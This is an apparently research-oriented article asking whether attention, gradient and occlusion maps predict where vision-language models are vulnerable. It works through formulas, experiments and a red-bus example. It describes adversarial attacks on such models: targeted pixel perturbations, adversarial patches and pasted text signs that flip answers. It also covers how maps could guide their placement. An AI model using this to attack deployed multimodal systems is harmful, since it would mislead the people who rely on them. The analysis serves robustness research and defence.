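# Can attention and saliency maps predict where a multimodal model is vulnerable?

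## What the maps show and what counts as vulnerable

An attention map or saliency map is a heatmap laid over a model's input, brightest on the parts that, by some internal measure, mattered most to the output. Researchers use these maps to check whether a model answered from the right part of an image. In security research, attackers use the bright regions to find where a small change will do the most damage, and defenders use them to decide which regions to shield or inspect for tampering. Both uses assume that the regions a model relies on are also the regions where a change can cause an error. Testing that assumption requires defining exactly what each kind of map measures and what "vulnerable" means.

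### From image to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces either text or a score for how well they match. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical design into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus on a city street, with sky above and pavement below, and the user asks, "What colour is the bus?"

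LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in attention research, handles the request in four steps described in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025). The encoder cuts the photograph, resized to 336×336 pixels, into a 24×24 grid of small squares called image patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A small network then converts the vectors into 576 visual tokens in the language model's input format. These tokens go before the words of the question. The language model then generates its answer, "red", one token at a time.

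Many newer models merge image patches into fewer visual tokens. Gemma 3 divides an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches but passes only 256 visual tokens to the language model, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL compresses every 2×2 block of encoder features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some models have no separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 12B Unified projects image patches directly into the language model, with one token for each 48×48 pixels. A map drawn over visual tokens can be no finer than the token grid, and a small road sign may fill less than one cell. In models with an encoder, the map is also less precise than the grid suggests because patches exchange information inside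 the encoder, so the token at a bus's position also contains some information about the surrounding street.

### Attention maps

The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. When the model is about to produce "red", each head compares a query vector $q$, computed at the current position, with a key vector $k_j$ for every earlier token $j$. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, give the standard formula, which for a single token reads

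$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The result is the attention weight: the share, between 0 and 1, with which token $j$'s content enters the mix at that layer and head. The weights add up to 1 over all tokens, words included, and in most heads the image gets only a small part of the total.

Laying one head's 576 visual weights over the photograph gives an attention map for that head. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so a single map for the whole model depends on which heads are chosen or how they are combined. Kang and colleagues found the plain average over layers and heads sparse and noisy. A few individual heads, such as the 24th in layer 14, consistently marked the object that the text named, and three of them were enough to draw competitive bounding boxes without any training. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*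 (2026) shows examples in which the average over all heads does highlight the named object, but mostly stops doing so when the 20 heads most responsible for retrieving visual information are left out. The two works disagree about the average, but both find that a small minority of heads provides most of the information about the object's location.

Other methods add further settings. Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers to trace how information flows through them. The version in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers only the last few layers of the encoder and, within each, only the heads with the most focused attention. Zhang and colleagues divide the attention for a question by the attention for a generic request to describe the image, because some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention whatever the question is. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar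 and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by estimating how much the output word's score would fall if each head could not attend to the image. To explain the word "sheep" in one caption, the method kept 71 of the 1,024 heads.

*AnswerMap* (2026) shows how much these choices matter. It compared maps with the point a model gives when asked to point at an object. The score is the probability that a map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, attention scored 0.38 at the layer picked in a preliminary sweep and 0.46 both at the last layer and with rollout. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the picked layer scored 0.63. A claim that attention does or does not find something therefore applies only to the extraction method and model tested.

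### Gradient maps and occlusion

Gradient saliency asks how much the output would move if a pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined it for image classifiers. With $S_c(I)$ the score of class $c$ for image $I$, the saliency of pixel $(i,j)$ is the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

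They also read the map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most, which explains its appeal to attackers. However, the derivative describes the model only for images very close to the original, and a pasted sticker changes the image far more than that. For a VLM, Zhang and colleagues took the gradient of the log-probability of the answer's first token. They found high values in featureless areas such as blue sky, and filtered those out before using the map. In the bus photograph, an unfiltered map might well show high values above the roof.

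Grad-CAM works one stage further in, on the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map to get a weight, and then add up the maps by weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

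ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of $c$ remains. The superscript $c$ marks the answer that the map explains, which need not be the one the model gave. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model "What color is the firehydrant?" and drew a map for each of several answers. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's lower body, the map for "yellow" covered its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. For the bus, someone who wants the model to output "green" would want the map for "green".

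Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left the ball beside the dog visible, that probability dropped sharply and the classifier switched to "tennis ball". The strongest internal signal may not mark the region that most affects the output. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

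Occlusion is the simplest form of perturbation-based attribution, which scores part of an input by changing it and measuring the effect. It measures whether a region is necessary given everything else in view. A grey square over one panel of the bus leaves plenty of red visible, so every panel may score near zero even though the answer depends entirely on the bus. *AnswerMap* measures whether a region is sufficient by showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether the queried object is in it. An attention weight measures how much one token's content went into another, not whether a region is necessary or sufficient.

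### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. People tend to confuse the two because a map that highlights the bus in an image seems to confirm that the model used the bus.

A map can be faithful to the model and still look wrong to a person when the model uses evidence that a person would not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background, because cars and highways appear together in its training data. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the road and look like a mistake. A VLM might likewise answer "red" because the street looks like London.

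Early saliency research relied heavily on how the maps looked. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a critical review, notes that the developers of several popular methods compared them by visual inspection, with no guarantee that the maps reflected how the model reached its output. Selvaraju and colleagues instead used occlusion maps as the reference for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method. Grad-CAM's correlation with maps of where people looked to answer visual questions was 0.136. Grad-CAM beat its rivals on faithfulness, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation, and two methods meant to show what mattered often ranked regions differently. In 2026, Wahba and colleagues described the faithfulness of attention weights as still under debate. Most later tests of faithfulness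 are deletion tests, which remove the regions a map ranks highest and compare the damage with that from removing random regions.

### What an attack is

An attack on a VLM is a deliberate change to its input that makes the output wrong in a way the attacker wants. The attacker's goal, perturbation budget and access to the model define the attack. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "green" (a targeted attack), which is usually harder. The perturbation budget limits the change. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount, which is often too small for a person to notice. An area budget lets the attacker make any change inside a small region, and the result is an adversarial patch, which is a visible sticker or sign pasted into the scene. An attacker who has the model's weights (white-box access)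 can compute gradients and attention maps directly. If the attacker sees only the outputs (black-box access), they have to use occlusion-like probing or a map from another model, which may not transfer.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves their goal. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing that goal and how much of the input the attacker may change, since almost any model fails if the attacker can replace half the image.

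These terms allow a definition of the thing that attention and saliency maps would have to predict. Divide the image $x$ into regions. For region $r$, let $B(x,r)$ be the set of images that match $x$ everywhere outside $r$ and stay within the budget inside it. Let $J$ be the attacker's objective, for instance the probability that the model answers "green" to question $t$. The vulnerability map is

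$$V(r) = \max_{x' \in B(x,r)} J(x', t)$$

or, in words, the greatest harm an attacker can do by changing only that region. Occlusion tries one fixed change per region, a grey square. $V$ takes the worst of all permitted changes, and there are far too many to check, so in practice researchers run an attack algorithm and report the best change it finds. That gives a lower limit on $V$. If an attack on the sky fails, the sky may be safe, or the algorithm may have been weak.

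$V$ also depends on the attacker's goal and budget. The region most vulnerable to faint pixel noise may not be the region where a sticker does the most harm, and a single heatmap can identify both only if they coincide.

### Three questions about one bus

People use heatmaps to answer three questions about the bus photograph: which parts of it the answer "red" depends on, whether "red" is likely to be wrong, and where a deliberate change to the photograph could change the answer.

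If vulnerability means dependence, the vulnerable region is probably the bus. Covering it entirely leaves the model with little evidence except the street, while covering a corner of the pavement has no effect.

An attention map can show which regions a model depends on without showing whether its answer is likely to be wrong. If the bus is far down the road and only a few pixels high, the model may attend to exactly the right spot and still get the colour wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested models on questions about text in images. In most layers, the region containing the answer received much more attention than other regions of equal size, and the difference was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also reports cases where attention was on the correct region but the text gave a wrong attribute. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*,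 Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured dependence and error in the same three model families. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation between how sharply attention was concentrated and whether the answer was correct was 0.001. Yet masking the 30 per cent of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models did need those regions.

Susceptibility to deliberate change can differ from both. The corner of pavement contributes nothing to "red", so a faithful map of the clean photograph leaves it dark. But VLMs read text in images, so the answer may change if an attacker pastes a sign there with the words "this bus is green". If it does, $V$ is high in a corner the original answer did not depend on, because the attacker has added evidence there. The bus itself is a more awkward target. Repainting it green changes the answer, but "green"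 is then correct, so this does not count as an attack. Faint noise on the bus might change the answer, or it might have no effect within the budget.

Dependence and susceptibility may still be linked. A region that already strongly influences the answer gives an attacker a way to change that answer, and for small enough changes to the region, the gradient directly measures how sensitive the answer is to them. Experiments are needed to determine how far the link holds for larger changes.

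### Forecast and diagnosis

A map can predict where an attack would succeed only if it is computed on the clean photograph. Once the sign has been added, a map can only help diagnose the attack. If the sign has changed the answer, the answer depends on the sign, so a faithful map should highlight it. A detector that finds pasted signs this way may be useful, but its success is evidence only of what the answer depends on in the altered image, not that the clean map would have highlighted the corner.

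Diagnosis can also fail if the map explains an answer other than the one the model gave. Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until a classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals, and the researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But a defender who checked only those two maps would have missed the attack.

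## What attention and gradients can predict in theory

The vulnerability map $V$ is impractical to compute exactly, but an attention map needs only one forward pass, and a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. Some calculus shows that whether these maps can substitute for $V$ depends mainly on how large a change the attacker may make.

### Gradients and tiny changes

Let $J$ be the attacker's objective for the bus photograph, say the log-probability of the answer "green". Let $g_p = \partial J/\partial x_p$ be its derivative with respect to pixel value $p$, where each pixel has three values, one per colour channel. The attacker may change each value inside region $R$ by an amount $\delta_p$ no larger than $e$. For small $e$,

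$$J(x+\delta) - J(x) \approx \sum_{p \in R} g_p\,\delta_p$$

No term in this sum can exceed $e|g_p|$. The attacker reaches that limit everywhere at once by raising every value that has a positive derivative by $e$ and lowering every value that has a negative one by $e$. The greatest first-order rise is therefore

$$e\sum_{p\in R}|g_p|$$

If $R$ has three values with derivatives 4, −3 and 2, and $e$ is 0.01, the best attack raises $J$ by 0.09. Random noise of the same size does not change $J$ on average, because its contributions cancel.

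Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the corresponding result for whole images and for other kinds of budget. Under a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, for example, the greatest rise is proportional to the Euclidean length of the gradient. The type of budget can affect which region ranks first. Suppose one region has a single pixel value with a derivative of 10 and 99 with a derivative of 0, while another has 100 pixel values with a derivative of 1. The second region is ten times as vulnerable as the first under a per-pixel limit, but equally vulnerable under a Euclidean limit.

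A gradient map is a vulnerability map for tiny changes if it uses the gradient of the attacker's objective and adds up the absolute values within each region. Published saliency maps often differ. The map of Simonyan and colleagues uses a class score and takes only the largest derivative over the colour channels. Zhang and colleagues filter out high values in featureless areas such as sky. This makes sense when looking for the evidence behind an answer, but an attacker would want to keep those values because they mean that faint noise in those areas can shift the output.

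### Where the gradient forecast breaks down

The forecast assumes that the derivative stays roughly constant over the change. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to about 3 per cent of its range, whereas an adversarial patch can move it across the entire range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate even for faint perturbations, but in their experiments on image classifiers the first-order term dominated, and vulnerability rose with the average size of the gradient. This supports the forecast for faint noise, but because the result concerns averages over many images, it does not establish that gradients correctly rank the regions within one image.

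A gradient can also be close to zero because the model is very confident. Suppose "red" and "green" are the only possible answers, and the model scores "red" 10 higher. The probability of "red" is then 0.99995, and its derivative with respect to the score difference is about 0.00005. Yet if an attacker pushes the difference down to −5, the probability of "red" falls to 0.7 per cent. The small gradient doesn't show how far the difference must fall before the probability drops. High confidence shrinks the gradient by the same factor at every pixel, so the ranking of regions stays the same unless the numbers become too small for the computer's arithmetic. Using the gradient of the score difference instead of the probability avoids this shrinkage.

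Choosing the wrong answer to explain is a more basic error. With $s_k$ the model's score for answer $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the derivative of the attacker's objective is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{green}}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial s_{\text{green}}}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x}$$

If the model is nearly certain of "red", this is close to the derivative of $s_{\text{green}} - s_{\text{red}}$. A saliency map for the current answer shows only the derivative of $s_{\text{red}}$. A greenish van next to the bus might not affect the score for "red" but strongly affect the score for "green". The usual map would leave the van dark, even though faint noise on it would help the attacker.

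### One attention layer

Attention weights are not derivatives, so relating them to vulnerability takes another step. In a single attention head, each token $i$ has a logit $z_i$, which is the query-key product $q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ from the attention formula. That formula, called the softmax, turns the logits into the attention weights $a_i$. Each token also has a value $v_i$, the content that the head passes on, and the head's output is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. An attacker who changes the pixels under a token can affect both its value and its logit. For the value,

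$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial v_i} = a_i$$

Changing one logit shifts all the weights, because they must add up to 1. The derivative of $a_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $a_i(1-a_i)$ when $j=i$ and $-a_i a_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_i} = a_i v_i - a_i\sum_j a_j v_j = a_i(v_i - o)$$

Both derivatives contain $a_i$, so a tiny change to a token with ten times the attention lets an attacker change the output ten times as much, other things being equal.

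In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derived the same gradients to study how attention heads learn. They added a vector $u$ that describes how the loss responds to the head's output, which makes the derivative for a logit $a_i(u \cdot v_i - u \cdot o)$. In an attack, $u$ depends on the goal, so it differs between aiming for "green" and aiming for "blue", while the attention weights are the same for both.

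Attention weights also have no sign. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient for a one-layer, multi-head text classifier and found that each head's contribution is proportional to its attention weight. They think this partly explains why attention and gradients often correlate. But a word with high attention may count for the predicted class, against it, or not at all if the final layer cancels its value. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier gave the most attention to "popular", which none of the gradient and perturbation methods ranked first.

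The following example shows what happens beyond tiny changes. Let the head's output be a single number that stands for the evidence for "red". There are three tokens:

- The sky has a logit of 3 and a value of 0.
- The bus has a logit of 2 and a value of 1.
- A corner of the pavement has a logit of 0 and a value of 0.

The attention weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the output is 0.26, all of it from the bus.

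Suppose an attacker changes the pavement so that its value becomes −5. The output falls only to 0.08, because the pavement has so little weight. If the attacker also raises the pavement's logit from 0 to 5, its weight rises to 0.84 and the output drops to about −4.2. The first-order formulas, evaluated on the clean image, predict an output of 0.04 for the two changes together, so the actual drop is twenty times the predicted drop.

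The same attack on each token in turn gives these results:

| Token attacked | Clean attention weight | Output with value set to −5 | Output with logit also raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.71 | −3.27 | −4.98 |
| Bus | 0.26 | −1.30 | −4.91 |
| Pavement | 0.04 | 0.08 | −4.18 |

When an attack changes only a token's value, the damage depends heavily on the token's clean attention weight. When the attack also raises the token's logit, the three outputs end up close together, even though the clean attention weights differed by a factor of twenty. Attention still ranks the tokens correctly in this example, but an attacker who picked a token at random would do almost as much damage.

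Whether an attacker can raise a logit that far depends on the model. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated attention layer to measure how much an attacker must change one token before at least 95 per cent of queries give it a weight of 0.99 or more. The necessary change shrank as the projection weights grew, as the number of dimensions rose, and as the average input moved away from zero. When the average is far from zero, the queries and keys form two widely separated clusters, so moving a single key towards the queries can give it the highest logit for all of them at once.

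Trained vision transformers appear to meet these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the query-key projection, which is the most the projection can amplify its input. In the first layer of ViT-B, it was 61 after training, compared with 0.8 for random weights.

Gradient maps tend to miss the route through the attention weights. On one natural image, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that flows through these weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that flows through the values. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient is close to what it would be if the attention weights were fixed. This can change how a map ranks regions, because a flat softmax shrinks only one part of the gradient, whereas overconfidence shrinks all of it evenly.

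### Attention sinks

The sky token in the example is an attention sink. It draws 71 per cent of the attention but adds no evidence, because its value is 0. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers who did the work on object-locating heads, found tokens of this kind in LLaVA-1.5-7B and other VLMs. The sinks lie mostly in the background and stay in the same places whichever word the model is processing. Their internal vectors have extreme values in the same few fixed dimensions as the vector of the token that marks the start of the text.

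Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks matter by blocking the flow of information from them to the text. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks also contributed less than other visual tokens when they multiplied each attention weight by the content it carries. An attention map that includes sinks therefore exaggerates their importance as evidence.

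But a token can have leverage over the output without being evidence for it. Removing the sky token from the softmax in the example raises the output from 0.26 to 0.88, because most of the attention it received goes to the bus. Kang and colleagues did something similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving 60 per cent of the attention on sinks, including those in the text, to other visual tokens. The score on one general benchmark rose from 31.1 to 33.7 when they did this only in heads that focus on the image. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks.

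Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the extreme values behind sinks in LLaMA2-7B, a text model from the family on which LLaVA-1.5 builds. Setting four of these values to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent, but setting them to their average over other texts made no difference. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they hold almost no information about the input. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), similarly describes sinks as a nearly constant quantity added to every token's attention output. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), weakening the sinks in language models moderately improves performance, while removing them completely always makes it worse.

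These findings are compatible with the result that blocking visual sinks is harmless. Kang and colleagues blocked only the sinks in the image, so the sinks in the text could probably absorb the attention instead. Sun and colleagues disabled the values that the text sinks depend on.

### From one head to a whole model

All of the sink experiments edited the model's internals, whereas an attacker can change only the input. The effect of a pixel value on one head's output is

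$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_p} = \sum_i a_i\left[\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_p} + (v_i - o)\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_p}\right]$$

The attention weight is only one factor in each term; the others measure how strongly the pixel affects the token's value and logit. For a sink, these effects may be very small, since the extreme values behind sinks hardly vary with the input. Faint noise on the sky would then have little effect, despite the high attention there. A stronger attack might switch off a sink or create a new one, but first-order formulas cannot predict this.

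The sum runs over all tokens because the vision encoder mixes information between image patches. The language model mixes it further, since each layer adds information from earlier tokens to later ones. By a late layer, the token at the bus's position may also contain information from earlier tokens, so attention to that position does not necessarily mean the model is using information about the bus.

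Two other features of real models weaken the link between attention and leverage. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token (the residual stream) instead of replacing it, so a head with a small output changes little, even if its attention map is striking. Different heads can also push the answer in opposite directions, and averaging their attention weights hides this. Lopardo and colleagues caution that their one-layer result may not hold for deeper models.

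A gradient computed from the attacker's objective back to the pixels includes all of these routes to first order, so it should predict vulnerability to tiny changes better than attention does.

### The impossibility theorems

Some attribution methods are meant to be more reliable than a plain gradient because they satisfy certain axioms. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input image, and multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features. Both methods are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each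 feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties do not help with questions about what happens when a feature changes. For example, let $f(x) = kx(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The function is 0 at both points, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 0. But the slope at the input is $-k$, which can be arbitrarily steep.

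The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide between two ways in which the model might respond when one feature moves within a given range around its present value. The output might stay flat or change, for example, or it might rise or fall. Two numbers measure the user's success. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting it when the first is present. The theorem needs two assumptions:

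- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

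which is no better than a user could do by guessing at random. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. The attribution alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two behaviours.

This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so attributions might work better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with convolutional networks on three image datasets. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and tested whether attributions revealed which pixels the output was sensitive to and in which direction it would move. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient all performed close to chance, although the plain gradient was sometimes much better on tabular data.

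The plain gradient's poor result is relevant to attacks on images because Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient identifies locally sensitive features perfectly if the change is small enough. Results were similar for ranges from 1 to 50 per cent, and below 1 per cent the researchers ran into rounding errors. This is a hard test because a single pixel usually has a tiny effect on the output. Attacks on a region change many pixels together, and their combined effect may be easier to predict than the effect of each pixel, but the experiment did not examine that.

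The theorem covers neither attention weights, which add up to 1 rather than to a change in the output, nor the plain gradient. It therefore doesn't prove that they fail, but they still have no guarantee of predicting the effect of larger changes. Running the model many times on changed inputs does provide a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that for a group of ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive group more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is impractical for whole images. Attack algorithms also run the model repeatedly, but they search in promising directions and don't provide this guarantee.

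### Necessary, sufficient and redundant regions

Occlusion also runs the model on changed inputs, but it detects only regions that are necessary for the answer, and a region can be important without being necessary. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) separates these cases for two inputs to a VLM by running the model on each input alone and comparing its answers with the one it gives for both together. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input was decisive. If each does, either was sufficient. If neither does, the model needed both.

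The same rule applies to two regions of one image. Suppose the front and rear halves of the bus each add 5 to the score difference between "red" and "green", for a total of 10. Hiding one half lowers the probability of "red" only from 0.99995 to 0.993, but hiding both lowers it to 0.5. Either half is enough for the model to answer "red", so an occlusion map that hides one half at a time is almost blank. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which VLMs often did not need any single region they attended to. Occlusion can reveal redundancy only by hiding regions in combination, and an 8×8 grid has 2,016 pairs of cells and about 18 billion billion combinations in all.

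What replaces the removed input also matters. LIME, a perturbation method for text, replaces random sets of words with a neutral token and fits a linear model to the results. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, for their one-layer classifier, a word's LIME score depends approximately on the difference between its attention-weighted value and that of the replacement token. If the two values are similar, the score is close to zero, however much the word contributes. The same problem might arise in images, for example when a grey square covers part of a grey bus.

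A region that is not necessary may still be vulnerable. Suppose an adversarial patch changes the front half of the bus's contribution to the score difference from 5 to −10. The total is then −5, and the probability of "red" falls to 0.7 per cent. Occluding the same half would lower the probability by less than one percentage point, because a grey square removes evidence without adding any for another answer.

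If covering a region with a grey square makes the model's answer wrong, and the attacker's budget allows that square, then the region is vulnerable to an untargeted attack. An occlusion map can therefore prove that some regions are vulnerable, but it cannot rule out vulnerabilities elsewhere in the image.

### A prediction to test

If this analysis is right, attention should guide small perturbations better than it guides adversarial patches. To test this, researchers could divide each image into equal regions, run the same attack on each one, and compare the damage with the attention that region receives in the clean image. For a small L-infinity budget, damage should correlate with attention once the sinks are left out, and more strongly with the gradient of the attacker's objective. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*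 (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive correlation with attention for a single gradient step, which matches the prediction for small perturbations. As the budget grows towards that of an adversarial patch, the correlation should weaken, and so should the advantage of attention-guided placement over random placement.

An adversarial patch also hides whatever is underneath it, so attention could help an attacker find evidence worth covering even if it did not show where added content would have the most influence. A plain grey patch of the same size in the same position would measure the effect of covering alone. The prediction fails if, after subtracting that effect, attention is as useful for placing adversarial patches as it is for placing faint noise.

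## Tests that randomise weights or replace attention

A map can reveal a particular model's weak points only if it depends on what that model has learned. Researchers can check this by altering the model while keeping the image the same. They have tested saliency maps mostly by randomising the model's weights and comparing the maps before and after, and attention maps by replacing the attention weights and comparing the model's outputs.

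### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for image classifiers. The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained model.
2. Give the top layer, the one nearest the output, random weights and compute the map again.
3. Work down through the network, randomising one more block of layers each time, until nothing the model learned is left.
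4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact. Their largest model was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

The label test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The network was trained until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of these images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a saliency method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels, its maps can't show what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

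The methods they compared included the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, along with several others:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

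The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even after every layer had random weights, so both methods failed. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they had randomised several blocks, the outline of a bird remained visible, and the absolute values of the old and new maps were still rank-correlated. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The same pixels still had large values, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer had become random.

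They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were as high as those of the two methods that failed, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure used.

### Maps that resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model at all. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. They explained this with a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $b_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. The gradient of the output $l$ with respect to a pixel away from the border is then

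$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} b_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}$$

In a uniform area such as clear sky, $b$ has the same value everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also show outlines because the image is one of the two factors.

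A saliency map that traces the bus in a photograph might therefore look much the same for a network that was never trained on images of buses.

### Objections to the weight test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only one digit. A random network's map may well highlight that digit, and a correct map for the trained network should too, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

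Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first group. After training, the guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one not yet trained on this task, it highlighted both photographs. They compared example maps by eye, which shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training but not how reliably it does. The plain gradient also passed, so they concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

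Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods when they randomised weights, but clearly better in a deletion test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. They traced the conflict partly to SSIM, which contains the factor

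$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is very low. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the model's weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to that.

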